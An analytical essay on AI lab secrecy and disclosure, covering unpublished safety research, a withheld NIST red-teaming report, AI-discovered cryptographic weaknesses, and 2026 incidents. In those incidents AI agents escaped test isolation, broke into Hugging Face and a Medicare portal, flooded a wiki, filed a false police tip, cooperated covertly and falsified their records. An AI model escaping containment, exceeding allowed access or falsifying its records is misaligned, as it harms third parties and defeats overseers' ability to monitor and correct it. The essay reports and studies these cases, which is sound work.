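Competition makes sharing harder for AI labs than for nuclear plants. Most electricity companies in 1979 had regional monopolies, so a safer plant in Ohio took no customers from a plant in Pennsylvania. AI labs are more like makers of self-driving cars, which compete with each other. The same essay cites interviews by Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) in which people in that industry said companies keep crash data to themselves because knowledge of safety gives them an advantage. One called data "the new gold",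 since the first company to solve a safety problem can be the first to sell its cars. AI labs share the nuclear companies' fear that one accident could hurt everyone, but they also have the car makers' reasons for keeping solutions private.

### Safety research that labs don't publish

Outsiders know that labs keep some safety research internal, but not how much or how important it is. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that most of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished and that the company should publish more of it. Leo Gao, a researcher there, said that OpenAI published most of its research relevant to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). Both could be right, because French-Owen saw most safety staff working on more practical problems, such as abuse, self-harm and attempts to get help with biological weapons.

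Accounts of the pressure on researchers also differ. Gao did not feel pressured, but warned that the average OpenAI employee might have a different experience. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, met resistance on several projects when he tried to publish work that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said approval had become harder to get, especially for a paper that described a problem without offering a solution. At Anthropic, one senior employee said in 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another later said researchers were generally free to publish but weighed the benefit against the effort.

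These are a few people's impressions, most of them anonymous, and *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that ordinary reasons probably explain most unpublished work. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next problem. Much useful safety work is engineering that adapts known methods, and the people doing it may not think it worth a paper. Publishing some results could help people build more powerful models or get around safeguards, and early findings may turn out to be false alarms. Some researchers also worry that models trained on papers about misbehaving AI could learn to misbehave.

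Other possible reasons are worse for the public. A lab might keep a safety method to itself to look like the only safe choice for business customers, or to be the first to comply with a future law. It might hide a method that works but costs too much to use, because if it published the method, people would ask why the lab wasn't using it. That would be a cherished error in Kantrowitz's sense, kept for commercial reasons. Nobody has documented a frontier lab doing this, though outsiders would have little chance of finding out.

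Secrecy does some harm whatever the motive. Rivals may release models without a protection that another lab has already developed, and several teams may spend months on the same problem. Academics have to guess what the labs are working on and may neglect an obvious question because they assume a lab has already answered it. Short research notes would make publishing less work, and OpenAI's blog for early safety findings is one attempt at this.

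### When publicity makes people less frank

Publishing more could also lead labs to record and test less. An employee who expects journalists, competitors and lawyers to read a safety report may leave out doubts, choose milder words or discuss the worst findings only in person. A manager may decide against a test whose result would look bad. Kelly and Dunn put their concern in writing at Babcock & Wilcox, and investigators later questioned Dunn about it under oath. The questioning was justified after a serious accident, but a cautious company lawyer might conclude from it that engineers should write fewer memos.

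The evidence for this effect in AI is thin. The OpenAI accounts describe resistance to publishing awkward findings, not to looking for them. Wan and colleagues' observation that companies fear lawsuits over reported risks is consistent with the effect, but nobody has compared how frank internal reports were before and after a rule made labs publish them. The effect probably depends on what a lab must reveal. A requirement to publish every internal discussion would discourage frank writing far more than a requirement to publish test results. This is especially true if the law also specified which tests to run, because a lab could not then avoid a bad result by skipping a test.

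Kokotajlo's estimate of 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower also depends on extra reviewers finding extra faults. If each reviewer has an independent 5% chance of spotting a flaw, ten reviewers have about a 40% chance of finding it between them, and a hundred have a 99% chance. But if finding the flaw takes information that the lab withholds from all of them, a thousand reviewers will do no better than one. Reviewers may also share a blind spot, or each assume that somebody else has checked. The Heartbleed flaw remained for about two years in OpenSSL, free software that anyone could inspect and that much of the internet used for security.

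At Oak Ridge, two visitors with the right knowledge and permission to walk around found what everyone at the plant had missed. Feynman also found boxes that Segrè had overlooked, so having a second expert helped. At first, access and expertise probably matter more than the number of people looking. Once somebody has found an error, a large public audience can make it harder for people who are attached to that error to keep it.

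### Governments that keep findings secret

A lab that tells only the government relies on officials, who have their own interests, to act on the information. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise organised by the US standards agency NIST and the company Humane Intelligence. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports that they found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Meta's Llama model, for instance, gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. The researchers also found some categories in NIST's own risk guidelines too vague to use.

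NIST never published the report. One participant confirms this in the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), mentioning that it was January 2025 and letting readers draw their own conclusions. People familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that such studies had also been very difficult to release under President Biden. NIST declined to comment, and the motive remains unconfirmed. The report would have been useful to the new administration, whose July 2025 AI plan called for the same type of testing.

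The government also classified most of its later framework for reviewing new models, according to The Spectator's *America's lead over China in the AI race is fragile*. The White House met the leading labs on 4 August 2026 to discuss the voluntary framework, which would give officials 30 days to examine a model before its release, including its ability to break into computers. Officials have good reason to hide the details of a test for cyberattacks, but that doesn't explain why companies and the public could not read the general rules.

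Critics from different political camps objected to the secrecy. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street think tank, who called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wanted a civilian agency to oversee AI "where it can be seen and questioned". Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79 OpenAI agents covert cooperation* describes a letter from Democratic senators as part of bipartisan pressure for a public framework. The critics also feared that secret rules would favour the large labs invited to discuss them, because smaller companies cannot prepare for requirements they have never seen.

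## When should a dangerous discovery be kept quiet?

Secrecy lets mistakes go uncorrected, but some findings are so useful to attackers that publishing them would do more harm than keeping them secret. The usual name for this problem comes from Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011).

Bostrom distinguished several kinds of information hazard. A data hazard lies in the details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, such as splitting atoms to power a bomb. An attention hazard arises when somebody points out which of many known facts is the dangerous one. Withholding the details of a finding removes the data hazard but may leave the others. If a lab announces only that it has found a weakness in a widely used code, other people still learn that the weakness exists and is worth looking for.

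### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed asking whether publishing a dangerous finding would help people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. The answer depends on whether attackers would soon have the knowledge anyway, how well each side can use it, whether more researchers would help to find a remedy, and how hard it is to get the remedy to everyone who needs it.

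Software flaws usually do well on this test. The maker can often write a patch within days or weeks and send it to millions of machines. The published flaw is useless against any machine that has the patch.

Dangerous biological methods are often poor candidates for publication, because the human body can't be patched like software. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, but even with an enormous effort, the first fully tested vaccines didn't arrive until December. If someone published a method for making a virus more dangerous, attackers would have it immediately, while defenders might need a year or more to respond.

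Biologists have found it hard to share dangerous research selectively. In 2011 two teams produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, and a US advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods. The journals published both papers in full in 2012, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the details only to people who needed them.

Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply copying the disclosure habits of computer security. An AI model that writes convincing lies, for example, exploits people's trust, which no company can fix with an update.

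### Telling the maker first

Security researchers handle most software flaws through coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately and publishes once a patch is out or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally sets a 90-day deadline. Coin Insider's *Top Cryptographers Form Review Group as AI Fuels Security Debate* describes a recent example, in which an AI scan in October found a bug that could crash Bitcoin's main software. The developers confirmed it and released patches before telling the public.

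The deadline matters because a company that could keep a flaw secret forever would have little reason to fix it. An attacker may also find the flaw in the meantime. If the chance of that is 2% a month, a secret has a 94% chance of lasting three months but only a 38% chance of lasting four years. Coordinated disclosure therefore works well for flaws that a single maker can fix quickly. It works much less well for a weakness in a mathematical method, because thousands of companies may have built the method into their products, and telling all of them is nearly the same as publishing.

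### Models that find flaws

A lab whose model finds software flaws must decide what to do about each flaw and who may use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld the unpatched flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found and gave only chosen organisations access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the founding partners included Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Apple and Cisco. The programme later grew to about 200 organisations, including NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and within weeks it had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. These partners make or run software that many other people depend on, so their repairs also protect customers who never had access to the model.

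OpenAI chose a narrower restriction for its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned a broad release but would at first let only trusted testers use Astra's strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI had rated those abilities "critical", which in the 2025 version of its safety framework meant roughly that a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. This approach lets far more people benefit from the rest of the model, but it relies on safeguards holding up when ordinary customers try to get around them, whereas Anthropic had to rely on its partners' security.

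Either way, defenders get only a head start. In an open letter in August, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies called it the "defenders' window" (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). They expected attacks to grow in number and complexity within months, and wanted organisations to use AI before then to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. If open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, as Epoch AI estimates, the window is about that long.

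How much that time helps defenders depends on how fast they can fix flaws, and models already find flaws faster than people can check and fix them. Schneier (2026), in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI*, expects that AI will probably soon write patches as well as it finds flaws, but thinks it is unclear whether attackers or defenders will win.

Some people without early access objected. Chris Peikert, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, asked labs to give academics their strongest models and enough computing time to test codes with them. He also wanted labs to publish their failed attacks, because a code that has survived a serious attempt to break it deserves more trust. Coin Insider quotes him as saying that uncertainty about what the models can do "muddies decisions about which schemes to trust" and reports his concern that it could drive people away from sound ones. Most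 academics would need the computing time as well as the models, since each of the two attacks Anthropic published in July cost about $100,000 in computing.

### The attacks published in July

Public-key cryptography lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. It also provides digital signatures, which let a browser check that a website is genuine. It depends on calculations that are easy to do but seem very hard to undo. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out that nobody has proved they are hard to undo. A large quantum computer could undo the calculations used in most of today's systems, so NIST, the US standards agency, has been choosing replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, through public contests.

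HAWK was a signature scheme in one of these contests, and experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found an attack in about 60 hours that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The person guiding the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work to recover a key fell by a factor of about 67 million, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. Larger keys remain impractical to attack.

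The model also improved an attack on a weakened form of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data. The attack targets seven rounds of scrambling in a version of AES that normally uses ten. Researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier seven-round attacks, but it is still far from practical because the attacker would have to get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages.

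Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave the US government and companies advance copies of the papers. On 28 July it published both papers in full, along with part of the model's raw chain of thought from the AES work and code that demonstrates the HAWK attack. HAWK's designers withdrew their scheme from the contest the next day.

Shevlane and Dafoe's test clearly favours publication here. No product used HAWK, the contest exists to expose such weaknesses, and keeping quiet could have led NIST to approve a weak standard. The attack might not have stayed secret for long anyway. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had attacked HAWK with a different mathematical method.

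Even this short delay left outside experts with outdated information. Schneier wrote in a post dated 2 June that AI "isn't advancing cryptography", and Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack the same month. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that researchers would need a plan for what to do if a model found weaknesses with immediate real-world effects.

### Rumours in late November

Anthropic's next results concerned lattices, grids of points in many dimensions that underlie two post-quantum standards NIST had already adopted. Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It* reports that the company sent drafts to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published four papers on 30 November. One describes a way a quantum computer could solve some of the underlying problems faster than before, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. The Tech Portal's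 *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) cites an independent panel's estimate that breaking today's standards this way would take a number of operations at least 302 digits long.

Before publication, outsiders knew only that something was coming. On 26 November the journal *Nature* ran a headline asking whether AI had cracked internet encryption, though it described the breakthrough as a rumour. By the weekend people were speculating about RSA-2048, a widely used system that the papers did not affect. According to Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title. A hash protects a long document well, but people can guess a short title, and somebody had recovered this one by the next morning.

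The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, told the public before the release that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes him asking afterwards why this had been left to "random folks like me". Others called the secrecy shameful and unnecessary. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) puts more of the blame on commentators who would not wait for the papers.

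Two weeks of expert review was reasonable, since the reviewers might have found a mistake. But Anthropic could have said when the rumours started that the work did not threaten any system in use. The drawback is that if a lab always reassures people about harmless findings, they can infer from its silence that a finding is dangerous.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, the independent panel that assessed the papers, had formed the same weekend. According to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026), its 21 members advise on how to disclose a weakness and how to tell the people it affects. Such a group partly makes up for the lack of a single maker to notify. The panel also called on labs to share which systems they had attacked without success.

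### The undisclosed discoveries

On 2 December three US agencies, including the NSA, announced that AI discoveries affected some cryptography already in use. They saw no immediate, widespread threat, and did not name the discoveries or the systems. The NSA told operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, urged everyone to do the same.

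The government had also tried to limit the research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* reports that the NSA wanted the two labs to do this work only in small, defined teams that coordinated closely with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) adds that intelligence officials feared China could steal the results, and that it was unclear whether every lab had paused.

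OpenAI and Anthropic replied in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. They said these weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop such attacks. They did not mention the NSA's request, but they defended continued testing.

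The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. According to VandeHei, the labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Both accounts can be true, but if they are, the public's safety depends partly on how few organisations have that much computing power and know how to use it to break encryption.

### Goldwasser's argument against slowing research

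The companies cited Shafi Goldwasser in support of their position. She won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work on cryptography, and had argued that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, a pause mainly delays the defenders, who need to know which systems are weak.

The year's events give this argument some support. Two teams attacked HAWK independently, and OpenAI and Anthropic each found weaknesses in current cryptography without the other's help. Continued research is also useful for testing the new standards that governments are telling everyone to move to. In the lattice papers, a strong model attacked those standards and failed to break them in practice.

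But the independent discoveries all came from people using leading American models, so they do not show that a foreign lab with weaker models would have succeeded as soon. Research also produces results that somebody could steal, which was the officials' concern. The companies citing Goldwasser are not neutral, because they want to keep testing their models.

The disagreement may be narrower than the word "pause" suggests. The NSA reportedly accepted research by small teams under its supervision, and the labs say they have restricted access to their findings. The remaining dispute is over how many people should do the work and how much control the agency should have. Restricting the research seems easier to justify than stopping it, because the replacements still need testing.

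### Announcing the remedy without the finding

Officials took a middle course by telling everyone how to protect themselves while withholding the reason. This works unusually well for cryptography. The replacements already existed, and quantum computers had already given organisations a reason to adopt them, so a company can follow the advice without knowing what the labs found.

Moving to post-quantum cryptography will still take years. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the US government's deadlines for its most important systems are the end of 2030 for protecting communications and the end of 2031 for signatures. Most of its other systems have until 2035. OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to finish by mid-2027. Some steps are quick. Many web servers need only a software upgrade and new settings, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS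 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. Devices with cryptography built into the hardware may need replacing.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports that the NSA says attackers are already copying encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. New encryption protects future messages but not copies already made. In this respect a weakness in encryption is closer to the biological cases than to a software flaw that a patch removes completely, and the argument for withholding the method lasts longer.

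### What the public can check

The public can check the remedy much better than the warning. Cryptographers around the world examined the post-quantum standards in open contests. This matters because some people distrust the NSA's advice. Documents leaked in 2013 suggested that the agency had put a secret weakness into an earlier NIST standard. A cautious organisation can use a hybrid system, which combines an old method with a new one and stays secure as long as either remains unbroken.

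The public's only evidence for the discoveries is the word of people who know about them. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare: "Yes, we were briefed on something. Yes, it's a big deal." Such people would risk their reputations by exaggerating, but none has shown outsiders any evidence.

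The labs could offer more evidence without revealing their methods. They could publish hashes of their sealed results for people to check later, as Anthropic did for the software flaws. The joint statement includes none. For some mathematical claims, a lab could use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. Goldwasser helped invent the technique in the 1980s.

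The public also could not see how the government was using what it knew. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models after NSA scrutiny, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He still considers the handling of the encryption findings smart and proactive. Two members of Congress had asked for a classified briefing on AI and encryption on 30 November, which would at least let elected representatives question the officials and the labs.

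### What an attacker can learn

An attacker could learn from the original warning that worthwhile discoveries existed, and later announcements narrowed the search. On the day of the warning, The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quoted an investor's guess that a lab had found a faster way for ordinary computers to solve one of the problems behind current systems. Prince told organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older families, could be at risk. The joint statement then confirmed that the weaknesses were in the mathematics, not in particular programs.

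Browser makers were more specific. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* announced that from 15 March 2027 Chrome would stop trusting website certificates that depend on an issuer's P-256 key, a type that uses an elliptic curve. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also began moving away from P-256. Chaco Prensa's *Chrome mostrará advertencia en páginas web con ciertos certificados de seguridad* (2026) reports that nobody had shared the findings with Mozilla, but Mozilla understood that there had been substantial progress, without quantum computers, against at least one widely used system.

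None of this proves that P-256 is the weak system. The NSA had dropped it from its recommendations in 2015, and CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* quotes Kobeissi as saying that nothing suggested a practical break. But outsiders had a plausible target within days of a warning that named no system.

These clues are nearly useless to an ordinary criminal, who would still have to make a major mathematical discovery. They could help a foreign intelligence service or lab with a strong model and plenty of computing power decide where to look. Such an organisation had probably already considered the most widely used systems, so it mainly learned that the effort could succeed.

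Defenders needed the same details. A company with thousands of systems can use Google's notice to decide where to begin, which it cannot do with a general instruction to replace old cryptography. In November, issuers with P-256 keys signed about 173 million new certificates, 27.5% of the total in one count. Google gave website owners about 100 days to replace theirs, close to the usual deadline for a software flaw.

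## How soon did outsiders learn of the warning signs of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic say they promptly told the US government about the weaknesses they found in encryption. They were slower to tell some of the people whose systems their models had entered. In 2026 both companies discovered that AI agents in internal tests had broken into other organisations' computers or written to real websites, although nobody had asked them to.

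| Incident | When it happened | When the lab noticed | When the lab told those affected | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter the systems of three organisations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents write thousands of posts on a German wiki | From mid-May | Some weeks before September | Unknown | 4 September, through outside researchers |
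| An OpenAI agent breaches an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July, through Hugging Face; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| A Claude model sends Philadelphia police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

Much of the delay came before the labs had noticed the incidents. The false tip took 83 days to become public, and Anthropic was unaware of it for the first 72. The Medicare breach took 97 days, and up to 54 of those passed before OpenAI recorded it. A legal deadline that runs from discovery would not have shortened this part of the delay. Better monitoring might have, since the labs already held the records and found both incidents by reviewing past tests.

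### Missed signals before the Hugging Face attack

In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to isolate them. They cooperated without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to learn how the test was scored. They also falsified parts of their own records.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists several earlier warning signs. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline, made repairs and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet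 realise how much the agents were communicating. As at Babcock & Wilcox before Three Mile Island, some people in the organisation had seen part of the danger, but their knowledge did not lead to action in time.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. After another internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left. The two companies shared their findings on 20 July, and OpenAI's involvement became clear. Hugging Face had already found an OpenAI server address in its own investigation, so OpenAI probably could not have hidden its role for long.

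OpenAI published the main fact one day later, but its first account was incomplete. By the end of July it had found more affected organisations than it first reported, according to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026). On 5 August its staff told a security conference that the agents' unsanctioned messages went back to May. OpenAI published the full report on 26 August, three months after the first signal, and acknowledged in it that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

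### Slow notice in Canberra and Philadelphia

The Medicare case is unusually well documented because the Australian government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the dates from them. An agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public.

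Nobody at the agency saw the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The government caused some of the delay, but the public would have waited at least 83 days even if ministers had announced the breach as soon as the email arrived.

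ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI explained the gap of about a month between discovery and notice by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts". That would be a good reason to delay a public statement, but it is a weaker reason for not warning the agency, since coordinated disclosure starts with telling whoever can fix the flaw.

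The harm seems to have been small. Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that the portal held aggregated figures on healthcare use but no individual medical histories or bank details. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also wanted to know why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion.

The Philadelphia incident happened during a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a police page about unsolved murders, it filled in the form with a made-up sighting. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had forbidden Claude to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not banned submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator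 received it.

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic ended the automated test after finding the tip on 28 September. The company told the police nine days later and published its report two days after that. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Most of that delay was in detecting the tip. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, adds that Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases involving government bodies and notified each agency.

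### An incident OpenAI chose not to publish

In the wiki case, OpenAI knew what had happened and kept quiet. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how four outside researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the edit history of DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. They found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

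According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, Reuters had learned that OpenAI discovered the problem weeks earlier, while it was under pressure over Hugging Face. OpenAI's explanation was that the episode resembled others it had already shared. These accounts are compatible. Researchers learn less about how a model can fail from a repeat of known behaviour, but they do learn how often it fails. The wiki's owners also had an interest in knowing about the episode, regardless of its scientific value.

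OpenAI added that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents. *Fortune* reported that by 16 October the company's running total had risen to 19, from six in its September transparency report, and that most of the incidents dated from May or June. Outsiders therefore learned of many of them three to five months after they happened.

A running total of incidents depends on how much a company finds and publishes as well as how often its models misbehave. Of the 24 incidents that the evaluation group METR took from public sources for its list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This could easily be because Anthropic had written more down. METR also found that many public accounts contained too little information to judge how serious the incident was.

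### Six days inside OpenAI

The best outside evidence about the Hugging Face attack comes from three investigators whom OpenAI let into its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the terms of their access, so it is also useful for studying what outsiders can learn under a lab's conditions. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

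OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July. That left out the agents' first messages in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the question on whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreed scope excluded whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it arose in training, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and investigation had worked.

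The investigators originally expected to spend two days on site. On 30 and 31 July, they began with a partial set of the agents' messages and about 80 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents did and thought. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts, but the complete set of messages did not arrive until late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

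OpenAI invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August. They could now analyse the material properly, and found that their transcripts probably covered only a minority of the agents' activity. OpenAI repeated the check and put the share at about 30%. On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search that the investigators could inspect. They now had about 1,300 transcripts. To test how complete these were, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity.

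The extra material changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully falsified some of their records. If they had published after the first two days, as planned, readers would have missed one of the most important facts about the incident. OpenAI deserves credit for returning with better data, but the investigators could not have insisted on it. When the investigators first proposed a broader dataset, on 3 August, OpenAI chose to continue with the data they already had, because assembling the rest would take a lot of time.

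The investigators were never able to question the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI told them was also unavailable to its own researchers. They had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to search it. They caught Sol making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues had included more than 100 excerpts of raw chain of thought in their private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published one. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed details of how the research model was trained and used. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had made any important redactions that they were not allowed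 to mention. They wrote that it had not. This is useful because readers learn whether a redaction matters without learning the secret, though they have to trust the investigators' judgement.

### How independent was the investigation?

The investigators thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent". They praised OpenAI's staff for answering questions during a busy period and for sharing so many unredacted transcripts. They also found that most agents in the attack were looking for information about the scoring, although many news accounts had described it as an attempt to steal the answers to the test.

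METR depends on good relations with the companies it examines, and its staff knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this conflict affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI's comments also led them to change the emphasis and tone in places.

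Readers cannot tell which passages would have been different. The effect was probably larger on wording than on facts, since the report includes much that embarrasses OpenAI. But the admission is direct evidence that access by invitation puts pressure on the people invited. Evaluators with a permanent place in a lab would depend less on being invited back, though they would still have reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

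Critics at the time focused on what the public still had not seen. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions it gave the agents. Hugging Face had published a shorter account a month earlier with lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI's was almost all prose. Some of this restraint is sensible, but withholding the instructions is harder to justify, since they would help outsiders judge how far the agents had departed from what OpenAI asked.

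The narrow scope seems a more serious weakness than the redactions. The investigators did not assess why OpenAI's staff had let the tests continue after the earlier alerts. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its key findings, but CrowdStrike was working as OpenAI's adviser. The public has mainly OpenAI's own account of how it missed the warning signs.

### What changed because the public knew

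Anthropic's response is the clearest example of a disclosure making a difference. OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the announcement prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July, and it stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake let them reach the internet.

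Anthropic could have run this search at any time. It described its review as proactive, unlike OpenAI's, but it might have taken much longer to look if OpenAI had said nothing. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions either. OpenAI's disclosure thus led to warnings for companies that had no connection with OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a wider search later brought the total to four incidents. Google and Meta have also disclosed cases of their agents accessing outside systems.

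Anthropic then changed its practices. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The check blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic would have needed such a check once it knew about its own incidents, but it learned of them through a search prompted by a competitor's disclosure.

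Publicity played a much smaller part in OpenAI's emergency measures. OpenAI began stopping the hacking tests on 19 July, two days before its announcement and before it knew of any link to Hugging Face. The agents had got into its own infrastructure, which was reason enough to stop. By 25 July it had halted all training and use of the research model responsible. Its plans for tighter isolation, closer monitoring of chains of thought and a clearer procedure for raising alarms also protect the company. Public attention may have made these plans more thorough or sped them up, but outsiders cannot measure that.

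Other cautious decisions that summer had a different cause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. The company was responding to how capable the model might be, and its rules gave it a reason to slow down whether or not anyone knew about the Hugging Face incident.

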